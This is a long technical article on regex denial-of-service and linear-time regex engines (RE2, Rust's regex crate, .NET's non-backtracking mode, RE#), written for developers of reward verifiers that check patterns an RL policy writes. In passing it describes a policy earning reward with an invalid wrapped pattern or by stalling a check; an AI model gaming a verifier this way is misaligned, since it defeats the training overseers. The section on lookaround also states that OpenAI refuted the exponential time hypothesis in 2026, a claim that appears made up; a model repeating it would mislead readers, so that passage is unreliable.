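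Matching time also depended on whether the engine had to match the whole string or could start anywhere. RE2 took 3.7 seconds to search for `t[\d|\w]{32}` anywhere in an attack string, but 2 milliseconds to check whether the whole string matched. This pattern matches exactly 33 characters, so a whole-string check can stop soon after that, while a search has to consider a new starting point at every character. Rust's crate also searches from every position by default. A verifier that checks whether an entire string fits a pattern should therefore anchor the pattern at both ends, although this does not help with patterns that begin with `.*`.

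The team then applied EvilStrGen to 85 projects written in Go and Rust and confirmed 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, none of which GadgetCA had found. One was in a widely used Go function that removes HTML tags from text. The function took 769 seconds to process a 10-megabyte string.

That function can also be slow because it has to find every match to replace all tags and comments. On text that repeats `<!--<b>`, each search reads to the end of the text looking for a closing `-->` before matching the `<b>`. A verifier that strips tags from an output before grading it could have the same problem.

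### Compiling without a time limit in vLLM

CVE-2026-55574, the vLLM flaw in which `(a+)+b` hung a worker during compilation, became public in July 2026. vLLM passes a user's regex to one of several libraries, which it calls backends, and before version 0.24.0 it did not limit how long they could run. With the xgrammar backend, vLLM sent the pattern straight to the compiler. With the outlines backend, a validation step rejected lookaround and backreferences but did not check how large the result might become.

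The DFA for this pattern needs only three states: the start, after one or more *a*'s, and after the final *b*. (A fourth can represent text that can no longer match.) The standard method of converting an NFA to a DFA produces these states directly, so the explosion of DFA states that GitLab blames does not occur with this pattern.

The outlines backend also builds an index from the pattern and the model's vocabulary, as shown in the pre-repair source code that vLLM publishes in its documentation. The index records which tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, are allowed in each state. With three states and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would have at most 450,000 entries, which does not explain a hang either.

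The cause of the reported hang is still unclear. The patch puts a timer around the compilers without changing how they work, and the comment in vLLM's repaired code repeats the explanation and the example without giving a measurement. `(a+)+b` is a textbook example of a pattern that causes trouble for backtracking engines, so whoever reported the flaw may have assumed that it does here too. Alternatively, one of the libraries may handle nested repetition badly at some other step.

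vLLM needed a limit in any case, because other patterns do cause such an explosion. A compiler that builds the full DFA in advance, rather than lazily, has to create all of the more than two million states that `(a|b)*a(a|b){20}` requires.

The new timer runs the compiler in a second thread and waits for a set number of seconds. If the compiler has not finished by then, vLLM reports an error to the caller. But Python cannot stop a running thread, so the compiler continues in the background and may occupy a processor core until it finishes. Several slow-compiling patterns could still tie up the machine. Setting the limit to zero or less turns the timer off.

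The repair also did not cover a third backend, lm-format-enforcer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), published on August 13, reports that a single unauthenticated request could still occupy a core and stall the structured-output feature. Version 0.26.0 fixed this. The developers had added the timer to each place where they knew vLLM compiled a pattern, so the place they overlooked had no protection. A time limit around the whole operation would have covered all three backends.

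### Settings for patterns the policy writes

For patterns from strangers, docs.rs recommends starting with low limits on both pattern and haystack and raising them only as needed. The following Rust function applies this to a verifier that asks the policy for a pattern and tests it on whole strings of plain English text:

```rust
use regex::bytes::{Regex, RegexBuilder};

fn compile(pattern: &str) -> Option<Regex> {
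    if pattern.len() > 200 {
        return None;                         // too long to parse
    }
    let build = |p: &str| {
        RegexBuilder::new(p)
            .unicode(false)                  // ASCII character classes
            .size_limit(100_000)             // compiled size in bytes
            .build()
            .ok()
    };
    build(pattern)?;                         // valid on its own?
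    build(&format!(r"\A(?:{pattern})\z"))    // match the whole string
}
```

The two numbers are starting points. Developers can choose better ones by compiling the reference solutions to their tasks and setting the limits somewhat above what the largest solution needs. Turning Unicode off keeps classes such as `\w` small, but tasks with accented letters or other scripts need it on, and probably need a higher size limit. The function uses the crate's `bytes` version because the ordinary version rejects some common constructs, such as `\W`, when Unicode is off.

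The function compiles each pattern twice, first on its own and then as `\A(?:pattern)\z`, where `\A` and `\z` stand for the start and end of the haystack, so that it must match the whole haystack. The first call rejects patterns that are valid only inside the wrapper. For example, `a)|(?:b` has an unmatched parenthesis, but wrapping it gives `\A(?:a)|(?:b)\z`, which matches any string that starts with *a* or ends with *b*. Without the first call, a policy could earn rewards for this invalid answer.

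The verifier should then call `is_match` once for each test string and cap the length of the strings, particularly if the policy also writes them. In Python, `google-re2` offers similar protection through its `max_mem` option and `fullmatch`.

Even with these settings, the check needs a time limit. In CVE-2022-24713, some patterns got past a size limit that worked for others, and a future bug could allow the same. The time limit should cover both compilation and matching, and the check should run in a separate process that the verifier can kill if it overruns. If the engine rejects a pattern or the time runs out, the policy should get no more reward than it would for a wrong pattern.

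## .NET: a non-backtracking mode beside a backtracking engine with timeouts

.NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, has two ways to limit how long a regex check can take, both in the `Regex` class. The default backtracking engine can stop a search after a set time. Since .NET 7, released in November 2022, developers can instead pass the option `RegexOptions.NonBacktracking` to use an engine whose search time grows linearly with the length of the text being searched. .NET never switches to this engine automatically.

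Toub (2022), in *Regular Expression Improvements in .NET 7*, timed both engines on patterns of the form `^(\w\d|\d\w){20}$`, which matches twenty pairs of characters, each with a digit and a word character in either order. The input was a string of 1s, one character too long to match. Since a 1 is both a digit and a word character, both alternatives match every pair, and the backtracking engine tries all 2^20 combinations before it fails.

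| Pairs in the pattern | Backtracking engine (ms) | Non-backtracking engine (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 152.44 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 4,895.82 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 160,748.51 | 0.17 |

### Derivatives: what remains to be matched

RE2 and Rust's crate turn the pattern into an NFA and track positions in it. .NET's second engine instead rewrites the pattern after each character. The rewritten pattern is called a derivative, an idea Janusz Brzozowski published in 1964. The derivative of a pattern *P* for the letter *a* matches whatever *P* allows after an initial *a*. The derivative of `abc` for *a* is `bc`, and for *x* it is a pattern that can never match.

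A few rules are enough to compute derivatives:

- A single character leaves the empty pattern `()` if it fits, and no match otherwise.
- For alternatives, the engine takes the derivative of each one and keeps them all.
- For a sequence, it takes the derivative of the first part and leaves the rest as it is. If the first part can match the empty string, the engine also considers skipping it and takes the derivative of the rest.
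- For a repetition such as `R*`, it takes the derivative of one copy of `R` and puts `R*` after it.

Take *P* to be `(ab|a)*b`. To find its derivative for *a*, the engine proceeds as follows:

1. Inside the group, `ab` leaves `b` and `a` leaves `()`. The group therefore leaves `b|()`, which is the same as `b?`.
2. The group can repeat and the final `b` is still to come, so this gives `b?(ab|a)*b`, or `b?P` for short.
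3. The repetition can also match nothing, in which case the *a* would have to match the final `b`. It doesn't, so this option adds nothing.

The `b?` covers both readings of the *a*, which may be the start of an `ab` or a complete `a`. A backtracking engine would try one reading and return to the other if necessary. Here, the remaining pattern includes both.

Taking derivatives of the new patterns in the same way produces only four that can still match:

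| Remaining pattern | After an *a* | After a *b* | Can the match end here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P` | `b?P` | `()` | no |
| `b?P` | `b?P` | `P?` | no |
| `P?` | `b?P` | `()` | yes |
| `()` | no match | no match | yes |

This table is a DFA, and each remaining pattern is one of its states. On the haystack `aab`, the engine goes from `P` to `b?P`, stays there for the second *a*, and moves to `P?`, where the match can end. As in RE2, the engine creates a state only when a search reaches it, and stores the result for reuse.

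### Keeping the number of states small

The engine groups characters that the pattern treats alike into classes, because a stored table with a column for each of .NET's 65,536 character codes would be enormous. *P* needs three classes: *a*, *b* and everything else. Moseley, Nishio and colleagues (2023), who introduced the engine in *Derivative Based Nonbacktracking Real-World Regex Matching with Backtracking Semantics*, report that `^\w+\d` needs four: line breaks, digits, other word characters and the rest. When a pattern has at most 64 classes, the engine can represent any set of them as a single 64-bit number, so it can quickly test whether a character belongs to a set.

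The engine also simplifies each derivative, because otherwise the patterns could keep growing. For `(a+)+`, the derivative for the first *a* is `a*(a+)*`. The second *a* gives `a*(a+)*|a*(a+)*`, where one alternative continues the current group and the other starts a new one. The alternatives are identical, so the engine drops one and returns to the same state. RE2 removes the same duplication when it deletes repeated entries from its list of live states.

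Other simplifications are harder to make in an NFA, where a state no longer corresponds to a readable pattern. For instance, after one *a*, `a?a?a?` becomes `a?a?|a?|()`. The first alternative covers the other two, so the engine keeps only `a?a?`. Moseley and colleagues found that such rules were critical for acceptable speed on patterns with many optional parts. The rules do not catch every pair of equivalent patterns, since detecting them all is PSPACE-hard, and the engine stops a comparison after 50 nested steps to limit the damage a malicious pattern could do.

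### Finding the match that backtracking would find

The order of the alternatives affects what text a regex extracts, but not whether a haystack matches. If an output contains two answers, each between `<answer>` tags, `<answer>.*?</answer>` extracts the first, while `<answer>.*</answer>` extracts everything from the first opening tag to the last closing tag. A new engine that ignored this difference could change which answer a verifier grades.

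Moseley and colleagues preserve the difference by keeping alternatives in the order in which a backtracking engine would try them. When the match can end at the current position, the engine deletes every alternative that comes after the choice to stop, a step they call pruning. On the haystack `abba`, this works as follows:

- For `.*?b`, the remaining pattern after `ab` is `()|.*?b`. Stopping comes first, so the engine deletes `.*?b`, and the match is `ab`.
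- For `.*b`, the remaining pattern is `.*b|()`. Continuing comes first, so the engine keeps both alternatives. It finds a longer match at the next *b* and no further one after that, so the match is `abb`.

To locate a match and its capture groups, the engine makes up to three passes, as RE2 does.

Moseley and colleagues proved that this procedure reports a match whenever there is one, that the match starts at the earliest possible position, and that it ends where a backtracking search would end it. They believe this is the first such proof for a regex engine in industrial use. They wrote the proof on paper and planned to formalise it in a proof assistant. Because the proof covers the algorithm rather than every line of the code, they also ran thousands of patterns through all of .NET's engines and compared the results.

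Testing revealed mistakes in the theory as well as the code. One simplification rule, inherited from an earlier Microsoft library, turned `a{0,1}|a{0,2}` into `a{0,2}`. Both patterns describe the same strings, but on `aa` a backtracking engine matches one letter with the first and two with the second.

### When there are too many states

Some patterns produce far more states than the engine can store, and the attacks on counted repetition exploit this. In .NET 7, the engine stopped adding DFA states at 10,000 by default and switched to an NFA mode. In this mode, it splits the remaining pattern at its top-level alternatives, so `P|()` becomes the two states `P` and `()`, and then updates each state separately. This is slower but uses much less memory, because many DFA states are combinations of the same few parts.

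In the current source file *SymbolicRegexThresholds.cs*, the limit is instead 125,000 nodes, which are the pieces the engine builds its patterns from. According to a comment in the file, one regex can use at most about 50 megabytes of memory.

The guarantee of linear time is for a fixed pattern. Toub gives the worst case for following a set of states as O(*n*·*m*²), where *n* is the length of the haystack and *m* is the number of states in the NFA. At each character the engine may be in all *m* states, and each may lead to *m* others. Doubling the haystack doubles this bound, but doubling the pattern quadruples it. (RE2's bound grows only in proportion to *m*, because its NFA states have at most two ways out.)

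For this reason, the engine estimates the size of a pattern's NFA in advance and rejects the pattern if the estimate is above 10,000. A counted repetition such as `a{20000}` is too large, though the cap is much looser than RE2's maximum count of 1,000. A pattern just under the cap could still be slow. With *m* at 10,000 and an output of 100,000 characters, Toub's formula gives a bound of 10^13 steps. Real searches take far fewer steps, but a linear bound this large would not protect a verifier.

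Developers can change the cap with the `REGEX_NONBACKTRACKING_MAX_AUTOMATA_SIZE` setting. The code reads it from AppContext, .NET's store of per-application settings, although the source comments describe it as an environment variable. The code ignores anything other than a positive integer. A lower value would be sensible for a verifier that accepts patterns from a policy.

### How fast it is

Moseley and colleagues compared .NET's new engine with the standard regex libraries of 16 programming languages, using 15 patterns on the collected works of Mark Twain. It had the third-lowest average time, behind Nim and PHP. Rust would have clearly won without one pattern, `[a-q][^u-z]{13}x`. The counted repetition in that pattern can multiply the number of DFA states by 2^13, or 8,192, but the .NET engine handled it without a visible slowdown. The comparison did not include RE2.

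Two further tests used Microsoft's own patterns. In the first, the team searched 5 megabytes of English dialogue for 184 patterns that list words and phrases. The new engine was 4.7 times as fast as the compiled version of .NET's backtracking engine by geometric mean, and 24 times as fast in total. Its times also varied less, with a gap of 0.26 seconds between its fastest and slowest patterns, compared with 13.6 seconds for the backtracking engine. A DFA follows all the listed phrases at once instead of trying each one separately, as a backtracking engine does.

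The second test ran CredScan, a tool that looks for leaked passwords, on 188 code repositories with 15 gigabytes of text. With the non-backtracking engine, the whole scan was 9% faster than with the compiled backtracking engine and 26% faster than with the interpreted one. But on small repositories the interpreted engine was often faster, because the non-backtracking engine takes longer to prepare each of CredScan's hundreds of patterns. The team suspected that most of this preparation time went into sorting characters into classes. A verifier that receives a new pattern with every output and runs it on a few short strings would also spend much of its time on preparation.

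The backtracking engine can still be much faster on easy searches. Toub searched for `a.*b` in a thousand *a*'s followed by a *b*. The backtracking engine jumped to the end of the text, looked backward for a *b* and finished in 43 nanoseconds, while the non-backtracking engine read every character and took 5,541. Without the *b*, the backtracking engine retried from every position and took 44,889 nanoseconds, while the non-backtracking engine took 5,514. Both engines are fast enough here for any reward check, so the non-backtracking engine's consistent timing matters more in a verifier than the difference in speed.

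None of these tests used text designed to defeat the DFA. Under Su and colleagues' attacks, .NET's non-backtracking mode had the most vulnerable patterns of any non-backtracking engine, about seven times as many as RE2.

### What the mode refuses

Microsoft's *Regular expression options* lists the constructs that a non-backtracking pattern cannot contain:

- backreferences
- lookaround, which *RE#*, an engine inspired by this one, supports
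- atomic groups such as `(?>a+)`, which stop a backtracking engine from returning to choices it made inside the group
- balancing groups, a .NET feature for matching nested pairs such as parentheses
- conditionals, which choose a subpattern depending on an earlier result
- the anchor `\G`, which ties a match to the position where the search began

A program also cannot combine the mode with the options for right-to-left search or for JavaScript-style rules (`ECMAScript`).

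The constructor, which prepares the pattern before any search, throws a `NotSupportedException` if the pattern contains a forbidden construct or exceeds the size cap. Dev Leader (2026), a programming blog, still described the restrictions on backreferences, lookaround and atomic groups in May 2026. Forbidden options cause an `ArgumentOutOfRangeException`, according to the source file *Regex.cs*.

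Developers who have repaired their patterns for the backtracking engine may run into these restrictions. Microsoft's *Best practices for regular expressions in .NET* describes a pattern for part numbers, `^[0-9A-Z]([-.\w]*[0-9A-Z])*\$$`, whose nested repetition can cause catastrophic backtracking. Microsoft's repair, `^[0-9A-Z][-.\w]*(?<=[0-9A-Z])\$$`, replaces the outer repetition with a lookbehind. The non-backtracking mode rejects the repaired pattern because of the lookbehind, although it accepts the original and runs it safely.

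When a capture group is inside a repetition, .NET's backtracking engine records every piece of text the group matched, while the non-backtracking mode keeps only the last and throws no exception. For `a(\w)*b(\w)*c` on `a123b456c`, the first group yields 1, 2 and 3 with backtracking and only 3 without it. If a verifier counted the steps in a solution by counting captures, switching to the non-backtracking mode would make it find one step in every solution and give the wrong rewards.

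### The match timeout

The backtracking engine supports all of these constructs and relies on a time limit. Toub writes that catastrophic backtracking was the whole reason for adding timeouts to .NET. A program can pass the limit to the constructor or set a default for the whole application. If it does neither, the limit defaults to `Regex.InfiniteMatchTimeout`, which means a match can run indefinitely.

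The engine checks the time at intervals and guarantees that the work between two checks grows at most linearly with the length of the haystack. A search can therefore run somewhat past its limit, but it cannot try an exponential number of choices without a check. If a check finds that the limit has passed, the engine throws a `RegexMatchTimeoutException`.

The code in *Regex.cs* restarts the timeout clock for each single-match search, so a verifier that steps through an output with `NextMatch` gets the full time limit again for every match. With a one-second limit and 1,000 matches, a check could take more than 16 minutes without timing out. The limit also does not cover the constructor's work on the pattern, because the clock starts only when a search starts. A verifier therefore needs its own limit around the whole check, including the constructor call.

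Microsoft suggests three ways to handle the exception: try again with more time, assume there is no match, or give up and log the event. Assuming there is no match has the same drawback as vLLM's time limit, because it rewards any response that stalls a check for forbidden text.

### Choosing between them in a verifier

| | Non-backtracking mode | Backtracking engine with a timeout |
|---|---|---|
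| Constructs | no backreferences, lookaround or the others listed above | all that .NET supports |
| Captures in a repetition | last one only | all |
| Search time | linear in haystack length, for a fixed pattern | up to the limit, plus a little |
| Effect of a slower machine | longer search, same result | may turn a result into a timeout |
| Exception to expect | `NotSupportedException`, before the search | `RegexMatchTimeoutException`, during the search |

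Whether a search times out can depend on the machine. In Toub's timings, the backtracking engine took 4.896 seconds on the pattern with 25 pairs. With a five-second limit, that search would just finish on Toub's machine but time out on one 3% slower, or on the same machine when other programs were using the processor. Identical outputs could then receive different rewards during training. The non-backtracking mode's size cap doesn't depend on speed, so machines with the same .NET version and settings accept the same patterns and find the same matches, as long as they have enough time to finish.

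Either engine can also give different results on machines with different language settings, because .NET's case-insensitive matching follows the machine's language by default. In Turkish, the capital of *i* has a dot, so `FILE` does not match `file` under Turkish settings. The `CultureInvariant` option prevents this.

The non-backtracking mode is the better choice for a fixed pattern that it supports. A verifier should build the pattern at startup, so that an unsupported pattern stops the program before training rather than during a reward check. It can also set a generous timeout, since .NET passes the limit to this engine too (*SymbolicRegexRunnerFactory.cs*). If the pattern needs lookaround or backreferences, the developers have to rewrite it or use the backtracking engine and rely on the timeout alone.

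Neither defense is enough when the policy writes the pattern. RE2's developers had untrusted users in mind, but Microsoft assumes that the application's developer has written or reviewed every pattern. Its documentation states that timeouts and the non-backtracking mode are "not intended as a security boundary against malicious patterns". No developer reviews the patterns that a policy writes during training, so a .NET verifier for such a task should run the following check in a separate process that it can kill:

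```csharp
enum Outcome { Match, NoMatch, Invalid, Refused, Unfinished }

static Outcome Check(string pattern, string text)
{
    try
    {
        var regex = new Regex(
            pattern,
            RegexOptions.NonBacktracking | RegexOptions.CultureInvariant,
            TimeSpan.FromSeconds(5));
        return regex.IsMatch(text) ? Outcome.Match : Outcome.NoMatch;
    }
    catch (ArgumentException)          { return Outcome.Invalid; }
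    catch (NotSupportedException)      { return Outcome.Refused; }
    catch (RegexMatchTimeoutException) { return Outcome.Unfinished; }
}
```

The function returns one of five outcomes instead of true or false, so a syntax error, a pattern that the engine refuses and a search that times out cannot be mistaken for a failed match. If the outer process has to kill the check, it should record `Unfinished` too.

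## Backreferences and lookaround: what the engines refuse

RE2, Rust's regex crate and .NET's non-backtracking mode all reject backreferences and lookaround. The reason for rejecting backreferences is stronger, because nobody knows a way to match them that is fast on every pattern. Researchers published linear-time methods for lookaround in 2024, but the main engines have not adopted them.

### Backreferences

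The pattern `^(.+)\1$` matches any text made of the same string twice. A verifier could use it to catch an output that repeats itself. On `abcabc`, a backtracking engine first matches the group to all six letters, which leaves nothing for `\1` to match. It then shortens the group one letter at a time. When the group holds `abc`, the remaining text is also `abc`, and the pattern matches.

No finite automaton can check whether the second half of a text repeats the first. Suppose the first half has *n* letters, each *a* or *b*. After reading it, the automaton must be in a different state for each of the 2^*n* possible halves, because each requires a different second half. The pattern sets no limit on *n*, so no finite number of states is enough.

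Backreferences also break the merging of duplicate states that makes linear-time engines fast. Merging two partial matches is safe only if, whatever input follows, both can be completed or neither can. *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2024) calls this the uniform-futures property. The pattern `^(a+)a*b\1$` violates it on the input `aaabaa`. After three letters, the group may hold `a`, `aa` or `aaa`, and in all three cases the engine is at the same point in the pattern, just before the `b`. Only `aa` leads to a match. An engine that merged the three and kept `aaa`, the one a backtracking engine tries first, would wrongly report no match.

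An engine could store the captured text with each state and merge only exact duplicates. In a text of *n* characters, a group has about *n*² possible pairs of start and end positions, so *k* groups may produce around *n*^(2*k*) versions of each state. This is polynomial for a fixed pattern and may be tolerable with one backreference. A backtracking engine running `^(.+)\1$` on an odd number of *a*'s makes about *n*²/4 character comparisons, or 2.5 billion for 100,000 characters. Ordinary code that compares the two halves of the text needs at most 50,000.

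When the pattern can also vary, the problem is NP-complete: a proposed match is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. Alfred Aho published a proof in 1990. A translation in the style of one that Mark Jason Dominus described in 2000 shows why. It turns a logic puzzle, such as finding values for *p* and *q* that make "*p* or not *q*" true, into a regex:

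- The pattern is `^(x?)(x?)x*;(?:\1|\2x),$` and the haystack is `xx;x,`.
- The first group stands for *p* and the second for *q*. A group that captures an `x` means true, and an empty one means false.
- After the semicolon, `\1` can match the `x` only if *p* is true, and `\2x` can match it only if *q* is false.

Each further condition adds another `x,` to the haystack and another set of alternatives to the pattern. The pattern matches exactly when some choice of values satisfies every condition, so an engine that matched backreferences quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

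### Lookaround

Password rules are the standard use of lookahead. The pattern `^(?=.*[a-z])(?=.*[A-Z])(?=.*[0-9]).{8,}$` requires a lowercase letter, a capital, a digit and at least eight characters. On `Winter24`, a backtracking engine looks ahead for a lowercase letter, returns to the start, and does the same for a capital and then a digit. It then matches the whole string with `.{8,}`, the only part of the pattern that consumes text.

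A finite automaton can check this rule in one pass. It needs to record whether it has seen a lowercase letter, a capital and a digit, and how many characters it has read, up to eight. That makes at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 72 combinations. A finite automaton can also handle any other lookaround without capture groups or backreferences, because combining or negating regular languages always gives another regular language.

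Lookahead is hard to replace. *RE#* points out that an equivalent pattern in ordinary syntax grows factorially with the number of conditions, because it has to list every order in which the required characters could appear. Three conditions have six orders, and eight have 40,320.

RE2's stated reason for refusing both constructs, that only backtracking is known to handle them, still applies to backreferences but no longer to lookaround.

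### Matching lookaround in linear time

Barrière and Pit-Claudel's method works out in advance where each lookaround holds. Take the pattern `a(?=a*b)`, an *a* followed by any number of *a*'s and then a *b*, and the haystack `aabaa`:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from here on | `aabaa` | `abaa` | `baa` | `aa` | `a` | (none) |
| Does `(?=a*b)` hold? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

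The engine proceeds in up to three steps:

1. It fills in the bottom row by reading the haystack backward with the reversed pattern, `ba*`. By the time it reaches a position, it has already read everything that follows. For lookbehinds it reads forward. If one lookaround contains another, it does the inner one first.
2. It searches forward with an ordinary list of live states. When a state comes to a lookaround, the engine looks up the answer in the table and drops the state if the condition fails.
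3. If a lookaround contains capture groups, the engine runs it once more from the position where the match used it, to recover the captured text.

The total time is O(*m*·*n*) for a pattern of size *m* and a text of length *n*, the same bound as for patterns without lookaround. The table adds one entry for each lookaround at each position in the text. For four lookaheads and a 100,000-character output, that is 400,000 yes-or-no entries, or 50 kilobytes if each takes one bit.

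Barrière and Pit-Claudel's prototype supports nearly all JavaScript regexes without backreferences. They have no linear-time method for a lazy plus (`+?`) around something that can match the empty string, a construct they found in only 50 of about 1.5 million patterns. The third step depends on a JavaScript rule that clears the capture groups inside a repetition at the start of each iteration, so engines for other languages cannot use it unchanged.

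Whether any engine can do much better than *m*·*n*, even on ordinary patterns, is an open question again. In *Which Regular Expression Patterns Are Hard to Match?* (2016), Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk argued that some patterns need roughly that much time, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so it is false too, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and the 2016 argument no longer supports the time bound. Matching with backreferences is still NP-complete, because that result does not depend on either hypothesis.

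### Lookbehinds in RE2 and Rust

For lookbehinds that contain no capture groups, the engine can run a small automaton for each one alongside the main automaton. This needs no table because whether a lookbehind holds depends only on text the engine has already read. At each character, the lookbehind automata run first and record whether they match at that position, and the main automaton then checks the record.

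Barrière and Pit-Claudel tested this by matching `b(a(?<=ba*))*` against a *b* followed by a growing number of *a*'s. The usual backtracking engine in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and Node.js, read back to the start of the text after every letter, so it took quadratic time, while the new method took linear time.

Their group at the Swiss university EPFL then added the method to RE2. The change took 275 new lines, and the Systems and Formalisms Lab's *Adding linear-time lookbehinds to RE2* explains it file by file. It works only in RE2's NFA engine, so a single lookbehind prevents the whole search from using the much faster DFA.

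A similar patch for Rust's regex crate at first took quadratic time to find every match. Each new search starts where the last match ended, but a lookbehind may depend on earlier text, so the engine reread the input from the beginning every time. Systems and Formalisms Lab's *Adding lookbehinds to rust-lang/regex* describes the fix, which keeps the lookbehind automata running from one search to the next.

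Five patterns from Snort, the network scanner, contained lookbehinds and no other unsupported features. The patched crate was two to six times slower than Python's `re` on three of them and more than 70 times faster on the other two. In a separate test on input strings of length up to 100,000, it kept a steady speed of about 26 megabytes per second on the simpler task and 8 on the harder one. At the lower speed, scanning a 100,000-character output takes about 13 milliseconds.

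### RE#

RE# is a research engine that grew out of .NET's non-backtracking mode. It also computes derivatives, but it adds operators for intersection (`&`) and complement (`~`). A text matches `A&B` if it matches both `A` and `B`, so the password rule becomes `.*[a-z].*&.*[A-Z].*&.*[0-9].*&.{8,}`. The derivative of `A&B` is the derivatives of `A` and `B` joined by `&`.

For a lookahead, RE# stores in the state how long ago the match ended. The paper's example is `\d+(?=:-)`, which finds a price in the text `50:-`:

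1. After `50`, the remaining pattern is `\d*(?=:-)`.
2. The colon can only belong to the lookahead. That leaves `(?=-)`, with a note that the number ended one character ago.
3. The hyphen completes the lookahead, and the note now records two characters. The engine has read four characters, so the match ended after the second and is `50`.

The original .NET version of RE# accepts lookarounds only in the form `(?<=R1)R2(?=R3)`, where R1, R2 and R3 contain no lookarounds themselves. It therefore rejects the password rule written with lookaheads at the front, but accepts the version written with `&`. iev.ee's *symbolic derivatives and the rust rewrite of RE#* describes a Rust rewrite that allows lookaheads anywhere in a pattern.

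On a standard set of benchmarks, the .NET version of RE# was 71% faster than Rust's regex crate. The Rust version of RE# searched for capitalised words between spaces, a pattern with a lookbehind and a lookahead, at 265 mebibytes per second, compared with 25 for the backtracking library fancy-regex. On a case-insensitive search for dictionary words, which uses no lookaround, the Rust version ran at 505 mebibytes per second and the regex crate at 0.03. At that speed, the crate would need about three seconds to search a 100,000-character output, even if the text were ordinary rather than adversarial.

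The developer's blog post *RE#* gives the search time as O(*n*), compared with O(*m*·*n*) for the table method. This holds once the engine has built the states it needs. Like other lazy DFAs, RE# may have to create a new state at every character of an unfavourable input, and that work depends on the pattern. The Rust version returns an error when it reaches its limit on states or on how far a lookahead can extend. The developer prefers this to switching silently to a slower method. A verifier has to treat that error as an unfinished check, not as a failed match.

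RE# returns the longest match at the earliest starting point, while a backtracking engine returns the first one it finds. On `ab`, the pattern `a|ab` gives `a` in Python and `ab` in RE#. Yes-or-no checks give the same result, but a verifier that extracts answers could grade different text. The paper's syntax has no capture groups or lazy repetition, so an extraction pattern such as `<answer>(.*?)</answer>` would need rewriting.

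### What a verifier can use today

| Implementation | Lookaround it accepts | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| RE# for .NET | `(?<=R1)R2(?=R3)` | NuGet package |
| RE# for Rust | as above, plus lookaheads anywhere | crates.io package |
| V8's linear-time engine | lookbehinds without capture groups | in V8, behind a command-line flag |
| RE2 fork | lookbehinds without capture groups | source code |
| Patch for Rust's crate | lookbehinds without capture groups | proposed change, not in a release |
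| Barrière and Pit-Claudel's prototype | all JavaScript lookarounds | research code in OCaml |

The main RE2 and Rust projects have adopted none of this. RE2's README still rejected both constructs in December 2025. An outside developer, furkankoykiran, later proposed a version of lookaround for RE2 that looks back at most 255 characters. To support the proposal, *Bounded Lookaround Implementation* cites 61 approving reactions to an older request for lookaround and 96 disapproving reactions to the comment that rejected it.

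The README of Rust's *regex 1.13.1*, from July 2026, still lists lookaround among the features that nobody knows how to implement efficiently. The release notes for version 1.13.2, released on November 17, 2026, do not mention lookbehinds (*chore(deps): update rust crate regex to v1.13.2*).

RE# is therefore the only packaged linear-time option in the table that handles lookaheads. A verifier written in Python would have to call it through a small Rust or .NET program.

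### How often patterns need these features

Barrière and Pit-Claudel parsed 1,536,196 patterns from Stack Overflow, software packages and other public sources. Of these, 79,754 (5.2%) used lookaround, and more than a quarter of those needed only lookbehinds without capture groups, which the RE2 fork and the Rust patch can handle. Their parser rejected another 12.5% of the original collection for using backreferences or other unsupported syntax, so at most 12.5% of that collection contained backreferences.

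If a policy used lookaround in 5.2% of its patterns, independently each time, about a third of all groups of eight outputs would contain at least one such pattern. The real rate depends on the task. Negative lookahead is a natural way to specify what a string must not contain. For "strings of *a*'s and *b*'s that never contain `ab`", a programmer might write `^(?!.*ab).*$`. RE2 rejects this correct answer but accepts `^b*a*$`, which describes the same strings. If the verifier scores a rejected pattern as zero, GRPO gives the lookahead version a negative advantage whenever another output in the group earns a reward. This trains the policy to avoid lookahead, even though it works in Python, .NET and JavaScript.

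People run into the same problem when a service changes engines. In 2026, CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, announced that it would switch to a new regex engine for its configuration files on July 17. Its notice, *(Breaking Change) Regex Engine Update for Config Compilation*, warns that files with negative lookaheads or lookbehinds will no longer compile.

Some backtracking engines also reject certain lookarounds. Python's `re` requires fixed-length lookbehinds, so it rejects `(?<=Title:\s+)\w+`, which matches the word after `Title:`. JavaScript and .NET accept this pattern.

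### Same pattern, different verdict

The differences over `$` and `\d` between Python and RE2 extend to other engines, and unlike a refusal they produce no error. The pattern `^\d+$` looks like a plain test for a whole number, but the verdict on two inputs depends on the engine:

| Engine, default settings | `42` and a newline | `٤٢` (42 in Arabic-Indic digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Python's `re` | match | match |
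| .NET | match | match |
| Rust's regex crate | no match | match |
| RE2 and Go | no match | no match |
| JavaScript | no match | no match |

The newline matters because models often end an answer with one. A verifier can avoid the difference by stripping whitespace from both ends of the text before matching. Writing `[0-9]` instead of `\d` removes the difference in the other column.

Captured text can also differ between engines. When `((a)|(b))*` matches `ab`, the group `(a)` matches only in the first repetition. Python still reports `a` for that group at the end, but JavaScript clears the group when the second repetition starts and reports nothing.

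If the policy writes the patterns, its training data will have included all these dialects. A pattern that is correct in one dialect can fail a test string in another, and the verifier will record the failure as an ordinary wrong answer.

### What to do about unsupported patterns

For a fixed pattern, the best remedy is usually to split the lookaheads into separate checks. The password rule becomes:

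```python
import re2

REQUIRED = [re2.compile(p) for p in ("[a-z]", "[A-Z]", "[0-9]")]

def valid_password(text):
    return (len(text) >= 8
            and "\n" not in text          # the dot excludes newlines
            and all(rule.search(text) for rule in REQUIRED))
```

This makes at most three linear searches and is easier to read than the original. A negative lookahead such as `(?!.*password)` becomes `"password" not in text`. A lookahead at the end of a pattern can often become an ordinary part of the pattern. The blog post *RE#* notes that `a(?=b)` and `ab` give the same answer when the question is only whether a match exists. To extract the number from `[0-9]+(?= dollars)`, a verifier can use `([0-9]+) dollars` and read the captured group.

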